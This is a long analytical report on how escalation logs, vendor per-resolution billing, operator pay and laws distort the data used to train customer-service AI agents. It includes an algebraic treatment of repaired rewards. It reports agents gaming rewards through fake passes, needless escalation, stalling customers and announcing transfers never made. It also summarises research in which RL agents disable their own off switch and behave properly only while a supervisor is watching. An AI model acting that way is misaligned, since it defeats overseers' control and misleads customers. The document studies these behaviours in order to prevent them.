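A reward based on the final state of the customer's account can miss the same mistake. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCOMPOSER*, had models review their own work in simulated customer service. In one airline case, the agent repeatedly offered a compensation certificate that the policy didn't allow. The test still counted the conversation as a success, because the agent had correctly left the booking unchanged. These "fake passes", as the paper calls them, made up 7% to 50% of the successes stored for later use, depending on the model and the type of business. The reviewers were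 small models judging a selected set of their own conversations, so these figures don't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

### Escalating to protect a quality score

The opposite error occurs when the company scores only the conversations the agent finishes. Suppose the shop's agent is right in 98% of 70 easy cases and 88% of 30 harder ones. If it handles all 100, its score is 95%. If it escalates the harder ones, its score rises to 98%. All 30 were above the threshold of 0.85, so the shop pays €180 for operators to avoid errors that would have cost €144.

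According to Stoianov and colleagues, when T-Tech's agent was rewarded only for precision, one way it could avoid unsupported claims was to defer to an operator.

T-Tech limited this escape by making a hand-off eligible for reward in only two cases. Either the customer's last message contained words asking for an operator, or the question required nothing from the knowledge base and none of the agent's eight attempts had looked up customer data. Any other hand-off received zero. Under the final reward, even an eligible hand-off received less when another attempt had scored higher with a written answer.

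This rule would have given Marta's agent no reward for escalating, which was its best decision. She never asked for a person, and the agent had to look up her order before it could tell that it couldn't help. An agent trained this way might keep replying to her until she asked for a person. That would be riskier for a shop whose difficult cases involve money than for T-Tech, whose agent only provides information.

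### When penalising interventions worked

Robotics researchers have successfully used human interventions as a penalty. In *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a person watches a robot and takes over when it goes wrong. The robot's only reward signal is −1 for the last step before a takeover and 0 for every other step. A real robot arm trained this way learned to push a peg into a tight hole with a 100% success rate after about 20 minutes. On a cloth-unfolding task, it reached 95%.

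The method also let robots outperform their teachers. In a simulated task with a robotic hand and a pen, one teacher performed at about 10% of the level of a good expert. A robot that learned from this teacher's decisions to intervene scored 64 out of 100, while one that copied the teacher's corrections scored 29. People can often tell that a task is going wrong even if they can't do it well themselves. For support companies, this suggests that an operator's takeover could be useful evidence even when the operator's reply is a poor example to copy.

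The method worked because interventions mostly followed bad actions. The simulated teachers intervened about 95% of the time when the robot's action was clearly worse than their own, and about 5% of the time otherwise. When the teachers intervened at random, the average score on the pen task fell from 78 to 35. Scores also fell when the teachers were worse at judging the robot's actions.

In the shop's example month, customers reached an operator after 52% of the agent's failures and 9% of its other conversations. Escalation was still a signal of failure, though a weaker one than the robot had. But customers reached an operator after only 12.5% of plausible wrong answers, barely above the 9%. A penalty for escalation would hardly distinguish these answers from correct ones, no matter how many conversations the shop collected.

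The robot's situation also differed because it couldn't hide a dropped peg from the person watching it, and it had no way to ask for help, so a penalty couldn't discourage it from asking. The escalation most like the robot's case is a supervisor's takeover. But Wang and colleagues describe how some escalations at Alibaba came from a program that detected frustration. An agent could avoid those by keeping the customer calm without solving anything.

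### Which algorithms learn to avoid being overridden

An agent may have a reason to avoid human control even without an explicit penalty, because an override can stop it from collecting a later reward. Whether it learns to avoid control depends partly on the training algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021) proved this in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* for simple agents that learn a value for each action in each situation, and tested these agents in small artificial worlds.

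One common algorithm, Q-learning, moves the value of an action towards

reward now + γ × value of the best next action,

where γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The formula assumes that the agent will be able to take the best next action, even if a supervisor always blocks it. The agent therefore acts as if the supervisor weren't there. A variant that Langlois and Everitt call virtual Sarsa uses the next action that the agent would choose, and it ignores the supervisor too.

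Empirical Sarsa instead uses the next action actually taken, including any that the supervisor imposed, so it learns to avoid situations that lead to overrides. Evolution strategies try whole patterns of behaviour and keep the ones with the highest total reward, so they can find any way of avoiding overrides that increases that reward.

In one test, the agent could disable its own off switch before a supervisor used it. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while those trained with empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies disabled it. In another test, a supervisor checked the agent's behaviour in a simulation before allowing it to act for real. An agent trained with evolution strategies behaved properly in the simulation but exploited a flaw in the reward during the real task.

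Ignoring overrides has a drawback. In a third test, drinking a bottle of whisky gave the agent a small reward but made its later moves partly random. The algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, because they also ignored the loss of control.

These results depend on which action is penalised for an override. In the simulation test, each override lost the agent three points, but Q-learning attributed the loss to the supervisor's action, not to the action the agent had been attempting. Luo and colleagues penalise the agent's own previous step. That kind of penalty gives even a Q-learning agent an incentive to avoid people.

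Langlois and Everitt didn't test language models. Methods like T-Tech's, which make higher-scoring attempts more likely, seem closer to evolution strategies than to Q-learning, since they depend on an attempt's total score. If so, a support company can't rely on its training algorithm to ignore a penalty for escalation and has to design the reward correctly.

### Repairing the reward

A better reward charges the agent for the outcome the company cares about. Using the shop's costs, it could look like this:

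| Outcome | Simple reward | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent answers correctly | +1 | 0 |
| The agent answers wrongly and the customer escalates | −1 | −€40 |
| The agent answers wrongly and the conversation closes | +1 | −€40, estimated from audits |
| The agent escalates a case it would have got wrong | −1 | 0 |
| The agent escalates a case it would have got right | −1 | −€6 |
| The agent escalates because a rule requires it | −1 | 0 |
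| The agent announces a transfer but doesn't make it | +1 | −€40 |

Correct escalations now score as well as correct answers. They still take up an operator's time, so the shop could charge €6 for every optional escalation, which would put the threshold back at 0.85. Charging only for the needless ones makes the average cost of escalating 6p, so the agent should escalate when 6p < 40(1 − p), or p < 0.87. This makes the agent only slightly more cautious. A bonus for correct escalations would be riskier, because if they earned more than correct answers, the agent could gain by making an easy case look as if it needed a person.

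Operators' judgments of replayed cases, which are used to train the critic, can also show which escalations were needless. To check whether the agent actually transferred a case, the shop should use the system's log, which records whether an operator received it, rather than the agent's text.

For closed conversations, the charge has to come from random audits. Suppose the shop audits 5% of all conversations the agent answered, including those that customers later escalated, and charges €800 for each error it finds. The average charge is (1 − p) × 0.05 × 800 = 40(1 − p), which is the correct amount. This charge has the same form as the €100 charge for detected errors, but the agent can't influence which conversations the shop audits.

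Reviewers will still make mistakes. If they recognise 90% of real errors and wrongly flag 5% of correct answers, the threshold moves from 0.85 to 0.88, a much smaller distortion than the fall to 0.625. Rare, large penalties are a more practical problem because they make training unstable. The shop could train a critic on the audited conversations and use its estimates for the rest. The agent may then learn to exploit the critic's mistakes, so the audits have to continue.

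If escalations required by a rule carry a penalty, the agent has a reason to avoid triggering the rule, for example by splitting a large refund into two smaller ones. But if the shop drops these conversations from training, it repeats Cursor's mistake with the broken tool calls, and the agent can escape a difficult case by triggering a rule. It would be safer to let ordinary code make the transfer, check that the condition for it was actually met, and score everything the agent did beforehand as usual.

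The shop also needs more paired tests like the one based on Marta's case, where escalation is right in one version and wrong in the other. Some should include a tool failure the customer can't see, to test whether the agent admits the failure, and others a customer who explicitly asks for a person. Software can compare what the agent said with the log, but judging whether it stalled or evaded a customer takes a person or a language model. T-Tech's judging model looked for ignored requests for an operator, needless questions and similar faults. On 270 replies that were new to it, it found 75% of the faults that most human reviewers had agreed on, and 65% of its warnings were correct. Before Stoianov and colleagues revised its instructions, it had found only 42% of the faults.

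Correct escalations also have to appear in training, because reinforcement learning can reward only what the agent tries. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied agents that had to decide when to abandon a familiar action that had stopped working. When switching was rare in the data the models had first learned from, reinforcement learning made it rarer still. An agent trained to avoid escalation could have the same problem even after the company fixes its reward. If it escalates a certain kind of case 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has only about an 8% chance of including an escalation to reward. If it escalates 20% of the time, the chance is 83%. The company may therefore have to start with supervised fine-tuning on examples of correct escalations, mixed with ordinary conversations, before the new reward can have much effect.

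## How targets, pricing and pay distort the record

Even with a well-designed reward, a company may be training its agent on misleading records, because managers, suppliers, operators and customers each have their own reasons to cause or prevent escalations. Their choices affect what gets logged before training starts.

### Automation targets

Many companies have judged their agents mainly by the automation rate. *Conversation to Completion redefines contact center AI* (Nicole, 2026) quotes Ram Rajagopalan, who heads AI for contact centres at Zoom, as saying that many customers measured nothing else as recently as a year or 18 months ago. Rajagopalan is promoting Zoom's replacement for this measure, so he has a reason to call the old one outdated. Still, the automation rate is a flawed measure, because a call can avoid an operator and leave the customer without an answer.

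Suppose the shoe shop's managers have to raise the automation rate from 80% to 85%. In the example month, the agent closed 8,000 of 10,000 conversations without an operator. The managers could reach the target in at least three ways.

| Change | New rate | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Add missing pages and tools, so the agent solves 500 more cases | 8,500 / 10,000 = 85% | 500 escalations become real successes |
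| Stop counting the 600 customers who asked for a person in their first message | 8,000 / 9,400 = 85.1% | None, unless the same filter removes them from the training data |
| Ask two more questions before each transfer, so 500 customers give up | 8,500 / 10,000 = 85% | 500 escalations become apparent successes, 300 of them with unsolved problems |

A chart of the automation rate would look almost the same in all three cases. The third change damages the training data most, because it moves 300 failures into the group that a careless trainer would use as good examples. It also changes who reaches an operator, since the customers who put up with the extra questions are the most patient or the most desperate.

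Some companies don't consider a transfer bad. In *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team*, an account of using an agent on its own help site, Salesforce says escalation is often the right outcome. But the same team tracks escalation levels on a scorecard, which can turn them into a target even if nobody intends it.

Knight (2026), in *Contact center AI shifts focus to resolution*, reports that two analysts advise using broader scorecards that cover satisfaction, customer effort, employee productivity, cost and growth. The added measures help only if some of them include customers who gave up. Costs may fall and productivity may rise when customers give up. Nubank's researchers also noted that a company can raise satisfaction with the AI agent by sending every hard case to a human operator.

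### Payment per resolved conversation

Many suppliers now charge for each conversation their agent resolves, so their income depends on how they label customers who stop replying. The published terms vary widely.

Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its AI agent, Fin. According to Fin's price list, 24 hours of silence after the agent's last answer counts as an "assumed resolution", even if the customer left in frustration. Zendesk, another maker of helpdesk software, waits 72 hours and then has a language model read the conversation. If the model classifies the problem as solved by the agent, Zendesk labels the resolution "verified" and charges for it. Otherwise, Zendesk labels it "contained" and doesn't charge.

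Salesforce began letting customers pay per resolution for its Help Agent in July 2026. Prasad Raje, a Salesforce executive, defined a resolution for Martin in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. The conversation must have at least two turns of messages and no explicitly negative final feedback. It must also end either without an escalation or with explicitly positive feedback.

| Supplier | Price | When a silent customer's conversation ends | Charge for silence |
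|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom (Fin) | $0.99 | After 24 hours | Yes, if the agent's last message was an answer; no, if it was a clarifying question |
| Zendesk | Taken from an allowance | After 72 hours | Only if a language model approves the conversation |
| Salesforce (Help Agent) | $2 | After 2 hours in messaging or 10 minutes by voice | Yes, after at least two turns |

Marta left her first chat after one answer, and the three companies could label it differently. Intercom would charge for it as an assumed resolution. Zendesk's model would probably classify it as resolved too, because the bounced payment doesn't appear in the text. Salesforce might treat it as abandoned, depending on whether it counts one question and one answer as two turns.

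Marta came back a week later and opened a new chat. Intercom cancels a charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, so the charge for her earlier chat would remain. When Martin asked Raje about customers who close the tab and go to a competitor, Raje said Salesforce can't see why a customer leaves or what they do next.

According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, if a customer asks for a person, the software asks for more details, and the customer then goes silent, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. Training on that label would teach the agent that it had succeeded with a customer who asked for a human and never got one.

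A transfer can also be free or cost $0.99 depending on where the company wrote the rule. Intercom charges when Fin transfers a customer as the planned last step of a Procedure, but not when a general escalation rule triggers the transfer. To save money, the shop could move its large-refund rule from a Procedure to the general settings. Transfers from general rules get a reason code, while those from Procedures don't, so the log would appear to show a sudden rise in rule-based escalations even though customers would notice no difference.

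Definitions can also change without any action by the company. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) describes a new formula for the automated resolution rate that took effect on 18 May 2026. The old formula counted only verified resolutions, and the new one also counts contained resolutions. Suppose the shop's month has 6,000 verified resolutions, 1,500 contained ones, 2,000 escalations and 500 conversations that were only small talk. The rate is 6,000/10,000 = 60% under the old formula and 7,500/10,000 = 75% under the new one.

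Zendesk warned customers to expect the rise and is converting up to two years of old conversations to the new categories. This keeps its own charts consistent, but a company that exported its labels before May would have two incompatible sets. The 1,500 contained conversations are also poor examples of success, because Zendesk's own model did not approve them.

Under these terms, the supplier earns money when a conversation closes and the company saves an operator's time, so neither gains much in the short run from looking for unseen failures. The terms don't prove that any supplier designs its agent to make customers go away. A supplier that did this would risk losing the contract, and Intercom advises companies to set escalation rules that catch frustration before customers leave. Info-Tech Research Group's *Salesforce is putting deflection era customer service on notice* advises buyers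 to check whether Salesforce's billing definition of a resolution matches their own.

Other ways of charging create different incentives. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* also lists prices of $2 per conversation and about $0.10 per action. Salesforce earns the same per conversation whether or not the agent escalates, but under per-action pricing it earns more when the agent takes more steps. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* describes criteria that Sierra and each client agree on in advance, with no charge for escalations "in most cases". A client can therefore negotiate its own rule for silent customers, though Sierra doesn't publish a standard one.

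### Operators' pay and reason codes

Companies often judge operators by how many cases they close and how fast. Alibaba, for example, paid its operators by volume. Operators judged this way have little incentive to record reason codes carefully, because doing so takes time and benefits someone else.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of job in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In one version of their model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. Without a bonus, the worker does some of each, perhaps out of pride in the work. A bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the other one.

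Suppose a little more effort on closing cases is worth B₁ to the shop, and the same effort on accurate records is worth B₂. For each extra unit of effort on closing, an operator drops s units of effort on records. If operators don't mind uncertain pay, the best bonus for each unit of closing effort is

B₁ − sB₂.

With B₁ = €4, B₂ = €6 and s = 0.5, the best bonus is €1, although the extra closing effort is worth €4. If accurate records are worth €8 instead of €6, the best bonus is zero, and the shop should pay a fixed wage. When operators dislike uncertain pay and the number of cases they close depends partly on luck, any positive bonus should be even smaller.

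The result depends on s. If a good note helped the operator finish the next case faster, s would be negative, and a bonus for speed would improve the notes too. That could happen in a team whose members search one another's notes all day. It is less likely when only the people who train the agent read the codes.

Rushed coding can greatly inflate the count for a single reason. Suppose 200 of the shop's 2,000 escalations concern delayed refunds, but in a quarter of all cases the operator picks "Refund delay" because it comes first in the menu. The code then appears on 0.25 × 2,000 + 0.75 × 200 = 650 cases, more than three times the true number. The shop might spend a month rewriting its refunds page even though most of those 650 cases concern something else.

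There is little direct evidence on how pay for speed affects reason codes. The nearest comes from Airbnb's pilot, where operators' notes on missing knowledge matched their later actions less often when the notes were written after replying to the customer. That experiment varied the timing of the notes, not operators' pay, but it suggests that the explanation of what the agent lacked is easily lost, and an operator hurrying to start the next case has a strong incentive to skip it.

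Operators may also wonder why they should train a system that could replace them. Salesforce says its support staff became anxious about their jobs when the agent arrived, and the company was also asking them to analyse the agent's poor answers and suggest improvements. It presented the change as a chance to do more interesting work, but does not report measuring whether the anxiety affected the corrections. Anxiety might lead some operators to take over too early or write vague notes, and others to document every mistake to prove that the agent still needs people.

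### Customers who ask for a human

Customers bring habits from other companies. Someone who has learned to type "agent" on every website will do so here too, however good the shop's AI agent is. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, quotes the technology writer Gergely Orosz, who tested the chatbot that Klarna, a Swedish payments company, built with OpenAI's technology. He found that it recited documents and quickly passed him to a person, and he described it "basically as a filter to get to customer support". Customers who see an agent that way have little reason to explain their problem to it first.

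Agents sometimes misclassify other questions as requests for a human. In the early weeks at Salesforce, customers asked for help with products called "live chat" and "Digital Engagement", and the agent misclassified these questions as requests to talk to support staff. A log would show them as customers' requests for a human, even though a model error was the cause.

Customers may also ask for a human because humans make exceptions. The people surveyed about the torn shirt weren't operators, but they were more lenient than the language models, so a customer who wants an exception could reasonably expect a better chance with a person.

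This skews the operators' replies. Suppose 1,000 of the shop's customers try to return shoes after the deadline, and the agent refuses them all. 800 customers accept this, and 200 ask for a person. The operators make an exception for 80 of those 200. That is 40% of the escalated late returns, but 8% of all late returns. An agent trained only on the escalated conversations could become about five times as generous as the shop has been overall.

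### Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank

Two well-known reversals are often cited as proof that companies replaced too many operators. The published figures support a narrower conclusion.

In 2024, Klarna said its chatbot was handling two-thirds of customer service requests and doing the work of 700 full-time operators. EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* adds that the company expected a $40 million profit improvement that year. Klarna's original announcement also reported 25% fewer repeat inquiries and customer satisfaction on a par with operators'. Repeat inquiries and satisfaction were better evidence of quality than the chatbot's share of requests or the number of operators it matched, but Klarna didn't publish the comparison behind them. The chatbot probably took easier cases than the operators, which would make both figures look better.

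In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had led to "lower quality". He wanted customers to always be able to reach a human. The agent may have given worse answers, the remaining operators may have been overstretched, or customers may just have disliked the lack of choice. Each problem would have affected the record differently, but Klarna published no measure of the decline, so outsiders can't tell which occurred.

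The reversal was also small at first. Ivanova reports that Klarna had two new freelance operators at that point and still wasn't replacing most employees who left. Although Klarna had admitted a problem with quality, a spokesperson called the company "very much still AI-first".

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia more fully reversed the 45 customer service job cuts it had announced in July 2025 after introducing a voice bot. According to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. But the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, a notice to members, says calls were rising, the bank was offering overtime and team leaders were answering the phone. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank wouldn't share its call volumes.

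In August the bank withdrew the cuts. Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* quotes the bank's statement that the original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The union said management admitted it had not properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months.

Both sides could have been right about the calls. If weekly calls rose from 50,000 to 52,000 over a few months but would have reached 54,000 without the bot, the bot was saving 2,000 calls a week even as calls increased. (These totals are invented, since the bank published none.) A before-and-after comparison can't separate the bot's effect from the underlying rise in calls, but a trial that gave the bot to randomly chosen callers could have.

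The 2,000 calls also look too few to justify cutting 45 jobs. They come to about 44 calls per person per week, or more than 50 minutes per call in a 38-hour week, including breaks and follow-up work. Unless many of the jobs were part-time or the calls were unusually long, the bank must have been counting on other savings.

The case shows how staffing can affect the record. When team leaders have to answer the phone, operators have less time for notes and more callers hang up before anyone answers, so records from such a period reflect the queue as much as the agent. The case doesn't show how well the bot answered callers, because nobody published its error rate or the number of repeat calls.

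### Laws that guarantee a human

New laws can change which customers reach an operator even if the AI agent stays the same. Spain's customer service law, Law 10/2025, passed in December 2025, gives customers the right to ask for a person instead of an automated system. It applies to large companies and to providers of basic services such as energy, which have until late December 2026 to adapt. It also adds another speed target, answering 95% of calls within three minutes, but sets no target for accurate records.

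Since June 2026, EU Directive 2023/2673 has given consumers a right to human help when a company selling financial services at a distance uses online tools such as chatbots. The right applies before the customer signs a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The European Commission has consulted on a broader right to human contact as part of a planned Digital Fairness Act.

US Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. The bill would require companies to disclose the use of AI and, when customers ask, transfer them to a human in the United States.

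Suppose such a law makes the shoe shop put a "talk to a person" button on every screen in January. The agent, the problems and the number of conversations don't change, but 1,000 more customers ask for an operator. The agent has failed 300 of them and would have served the other 700 well.

| | December | January |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Automation rate | 80% | 70% |
| Failures among escalations | 1,300 | 1,600 |
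| Unseen failures | 1,200 | 900 |
| Precision of escalation as a label | 65% | 53% |
| Recall of escalation as a label | 52% | 64% |

Operators now see 300 failures that would have stayed hidden, but an escalation is weaker evidence that the agent did something wrong. If the shop trained a critic on both months and counted escalations as failures, the training data would label similar replies good in December and bad in January. A manager who looked only at the automation rate would think the agent had got worse.

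The shop should therefore store the date of the change and the screen version with each conversation, and audit random samples from before and after the change. Better still, it could show the button to a randomly chosen half of its customers before the deadline. Comparing the two halves would show how many extra escalations the button causes. After the deadline, the law would no longer allow a group without that access.

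### Countermeasures and their costs

The shop can store the billing label separately from its training label. Marta's first chat would have three fields: the supplier's status ("assumed resolution"), how the chat ended ("customer silent after an answer") and a checked outcome. The last field should stay "unknown" until a reviewer has looked at the case and the account data. The shop should treat a conversation as a confirmed success or failure only if it has a checked outcome.

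Reviewing takes the most staff time, about 67 hours a month for 400 reviews at ten minutes each. Automatic judges take less, and Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* describes one that must approve a conversation before it counts as resolved. But an automatic judge shouldn't be the only check when it belongs to the company that bills for the service.

The shop should also avoid using its audits to dispute the invoice. If Intercom refunded every unseen failure, finding all 1,200 would save the shop $1,188 a month, and reviewers might feel pressure to be harsh. The sums are small, but they would give the shop, like the supplier, a financial stake in the label.

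Waiting longer before billing is a cheaper improvement. Easol's *Agent Resolved tickets and billing* describes a seven-day period in which reopening a ticket can still change its provisional resolution. This delays the bill by a week and helps only if the software links the customer's new contact to the old one.

Paying operators for corrections deals with the problem that Holmström and Milgrom described, but a fee for each correction would reward them for rejecting more answers over preferences or optional steps, which already accounted for many of the rejections at T-Tech. Paying for the time spent would be safer. Three minutes on each of 2,000 monthly escalations would take 100 hours, and covering a random quarter of them would take 25. A second person could check some of the corrections for accuracy.

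Holmström and Milgrom also suggest putting easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs. The shop could have a few experienced operators write corrections for a fixed wage while the others answer customers. These reviewers wouldn't have seen the case as it happened, so Tomás would still need to leave a one-line note that the bank had returned the payment. A reviewer could then work out what the agent should have done.

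Finally, the shop can count a conversation as automated only if the customer doesn't return about the same problem within two weeks. In the original month, 1,160 of the 8,000 customers whose conversations closed without an operator came back, so the rate falls from 80% to 68.4%. This makes hiding the operators less profitable but doesn't remove the incentive. If the extra questions make 500 customers give up, and people return at the same rates as before, the stricter measure still rises from 68.4% to 72%. Of those 500 customers, 300 have unsolved problems, but only 120 of them come back. The other 180 count as successes unless an audit finds them.

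## Updating the agent repeatedly and testing whether it improved

A company has to keep correcting its agent because customers bring new problems, rules change, and each update affects which conversations go wrong. It has to decide where to make each correction, then check whether the new version solves more problems or merely escalates fewer of them.

### Where a correction can go

The shop can make five changes in response to Marta's case. It should add a rule for closed cards to the refunds page, clarify the instruction in the refund routine to look up the return first, and make the order tool report bounced refunds. It can also keep the case as a regression test and train the model on the repaired reply, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

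| Place | Speed | How to undo it | Reach | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Minutes to days | Delete or restore the entry | Questions for which the search finds it | The search misses it, or it goes out of date |
| Instruction | Hours | Restore the old wording | Every conversation that uses it | It fixes one case and upsets others |
| Tool | About a week | Switch it off, though payments already made stay made | Cases that need the data or action | The agent calls it at the wrong time |
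| Test case | Under an hour | Delete it | Every later version, but no customer directly | It enforces a rule that has since changed |
| Weights | Hours to weeks | Restore the whole earlier model | Potentially every conversation | Ordinary cases get worse |

The times for tools and weights are based on the experience of T-Tech, Cursor and Airbnb, and those for instructions and tests are rough estimates. T-Tech took days to edit documents, but software can write and test a single entry in two minutes.

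A missing fact usually belongs in a document, where staff can read, date and delete it. If the shop trains the fact into the model's weights, it can remove the fact later only by retraining or going back to an older model. Going back would also undo everything else the model learned in that round.

Better documents don't fix every error, though. In 207 test conversations that depended on the knowledge base, Stoianov and colleagues replaced their final agent's search results with the correct passages. The share of flagged answers fell only from 8.3% to 8.2%, so the agent's remaining errors came mostly from how it used the facts.

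They also tested whether better instructions could replace training. GPT-5.5 proposed 50 rewrites of the instructions for the untrained Qwen model, and the best one lowered the flagged share from 68.6% to 58.6%. The final trained agent's share was 8.6%, but that comparison is a little unfair because its reward was more refined than the score that guided the rewriting. Training on that same score, which combined precision and coverage, gave 32.5%, still far better than rewriting. Training therefore seems better than instructions for correcting a persistent habit such as making unsupported claims. A stronger model may need less of this training, since GPT-5.5 had a flagged share of 17.5% without any.

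### Turning conversations into documents

Some systems write the documents themselves. *Help Without Being Asked* (Liu, He and Zhang, 2026) describes Vigil, an agent at Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud-computing platform. Vigil joins a support chat after an escalation and answers questions that the operator hasn't reached yet. If Vigil has no answer and the operator supplies one, it saves the question and answer as a new entry. If Vigil answers but nobody clicks "Accept", a language model reads the rest of the chat and decides whether to keep, update or delete the entries Vigil used.

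From March 2025 to January 2026, Vigil processed 131,433 chats, collected 272,325 entries and gave 136,234 answers. The main advantage is speed. During an outage in June 2025, an operator told one customer to move a service to another machine by hand. When a second customer reported the same fault later that day, Vigil suggested the workaround before an operator replied.

A fix that works for one customer can be wrong for the next one with the same error. Vigil learned from one chat that a "SignatureDoesNotMatch" error went away when the customer changed how a file name was encoded. The next customer's error came from a bug in one version of Volcano Engine's own software. Vigil gave the old advice, the customer didn't accept it, and the review added the missing condition to the entry.

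Liu and colleagues measured how much this learning helped on 300 chats, using a language model to judge whether each answer was correct. Volcano Engine uses Seed-1.6 in its live system.

| Model | No learning | Learning without review | Learning with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 53.7% | 62.4% |
| Seed-1.6 | 15.4% | 40.9% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.1% | 39.9% | 42.3% |

The version without learning used only the language model, so much of the gain may come from having any company information at all. The experiment doesn't show whether learned entries are better than ones staff write. The last two columns are a fairer test of the review, which helped every model, but some far more than others.

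Even the live version got about four in ten answers wrong, and the review can miss these errors. If nobody mentions the topic again, the review counts the answer as correct and keeps the entries it came from, so a customer who believes a wrong answer helps to preserve it. Liu and colleagues argue that later chats will expose bad entries, but that happens only if a later customer or operator objects.

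*AI Knowledge Assist* (Laskar, Bouvier Tremblay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the contact-centre company Dialpad for companies that have no knowledge base yet. The system extracts questions and answers from call transcripts, groups similar questions, and writes one or more entries for each group. It is instructed to leave out personal details and answers that will soon expire. A manager can check and approve the entries before they are used.

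Laskar and colleagues trained a small model and tested it on calls from 20 companies. With GPT-4o as the judge, its F1 scores were 84.9% for extraction and 91.8% for the final entries. In a check of 100 conversations, two reviewers from Dialpad approved 107 of the small model's entries and 98 from a commercial model. But GPT-4o compared each entry with the call, so an operator's mistake would pass if the system copied it. Laskar and colleagues also didn't test whether the entries helped any customers.

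An agent can't use an entry that its search doesn't find. In *Iterate Until Retrieved*, Hazoom, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in two agents that serve business users and support engineers. The companies' document collections had a median size of about 450,000 documents. The researchers turned 100 users' corrections into short entries and asked the chat agent the original questions again. The search found the new entry 67.6% of the time. It found the entry 52.3% of the time with 110 similar questions from real traffic, and 35.1% of the time with support tickets.

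To fix this, they test each entry before publishing it. Software adds the entry to the collection, then asks the agent the original question and several paraphrases. If the agent doesn't find and cite the entry, a language model checks which documents ranked higher and rewrites the entry, up to three times. In one case, a general article on resetting your own password outranked an entry about who may reset a colleague's password. The entry passed after the rewrite added the words "another user's".

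| Measure | Plain entry | Example questions added | Tested and rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found for real chat questions | 52.3% | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Found for support tickets | 35.1% | 63.3% | 78.2% |
| Cost per entry | About $0.01 | About $0.01 | About $0.31 |

Adding five example questions to the entry, which takes little effort, produced most of the gain for chat questions. On a wider set of chat questions, the full method raised the share of answers that reflected the correction from 52.2% to 73.4%. The new entries also didn't show up in answers to unrelated questions. Of 1,400 random questions, 20 brought up a new entry, and all 20 were about its topic.

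In a live test, Hazoom and colleagues hid the entries from a random 20% of users for five days. Positive ratings in that group fell by 11.4% relative to the trend among other users. The result is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.055), so it is promising but not firm evidence that the entries help users.

### What three rounds of fixes do to the data

Once the shop fixes a common failure, that failure disappears from the escalations, so rare cases make up a larger share of the next batch. Suppose the shop starts with its 1,300 escalated failures a month and each round removes 90% of the most common kind.

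| Kind of failure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't find an order placed without an account | 800 | 80 | 80 |
| Refund to a closed card | 300 | 300 | 30 |
| Parcel marked as delivered but missing | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Late return that qualifies for an exception | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,300 | 580 | 310 |

Late returns with an exception rise from 4% of the batch to 16%, although they stay at 0.5% of the shop's 10,000 conversations. An agent trained on the third batch alone could easily learn that waiving the deadline is normal.

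Suppose the third round of training removes 135 of the failures over missing parcels but spoils 2% of the conversations that used to go well. If the first two rounds left the shop's 1,200 unseen failures unchanged, there were 1,510 failures and 8,490 good conversations before the third round, so it causes about 170 new failures and makes the agent worse overall. But if only half of the new failures lead to an escalation, escalated failures fall from 310 to 260 and the update looks like a success.

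The escalations also become a poorer sample of the agent's failures with each round. They contained 52% of all failures at the start but 21% by the third round. Mixing new corrections with older ones and ordinary conversations, as Airbnb and T-Tech did, protects performance on common cases, but it doesn't add the failures that were never escalated, which have to come from audits.

### How the agent shapes its next data

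The agent's behaviour also changes what customers do, and so what the next version learns. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. In its example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They write repeated retraining as

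θₜ₊₁ = arg min_θ E_{Z ~ D(θₜ)} ℓ(Z; θ).

Here θₜ is the current model, D(θₜ) is the data that appear while it is in use, and ℓ is the error. The next model is the one with the lowest average error on data that the current model helped to create.

Suppose the shop's agent predicts which refund questions will end in an escalation and offers those customers a transfer. Without any offers, 10% of customers would reach an operator. Every ten offers add five escalations, because some customers accept an offer they didn't need. If the agent offers a transfer to a share x of customers, the escalation rate is 0.10 + 0.5x. Each month the shop retrains the agent to make offers at the previous month's escalation rate. Starting from 40%, the rate falls to 30%, 25% and 22.5%, and approaches 20%.

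At 20%, further retraining changes nothing, because 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point. The agent's prediction is accurate, but half of the escalations happen only because the agent offers them. A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model that produces different data might do better.

Retraining provably settles at a stable point if small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data and the error measure has a suitable shape. Otherwise, it may never settle. When predictions strongly influence the data, a single stable model may not exist, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026).

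Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows how a penalty on large predictions can help. In the simplest version, retraining follows

fₜ₊₁ = (s + βfₜ) / (1 + δ),

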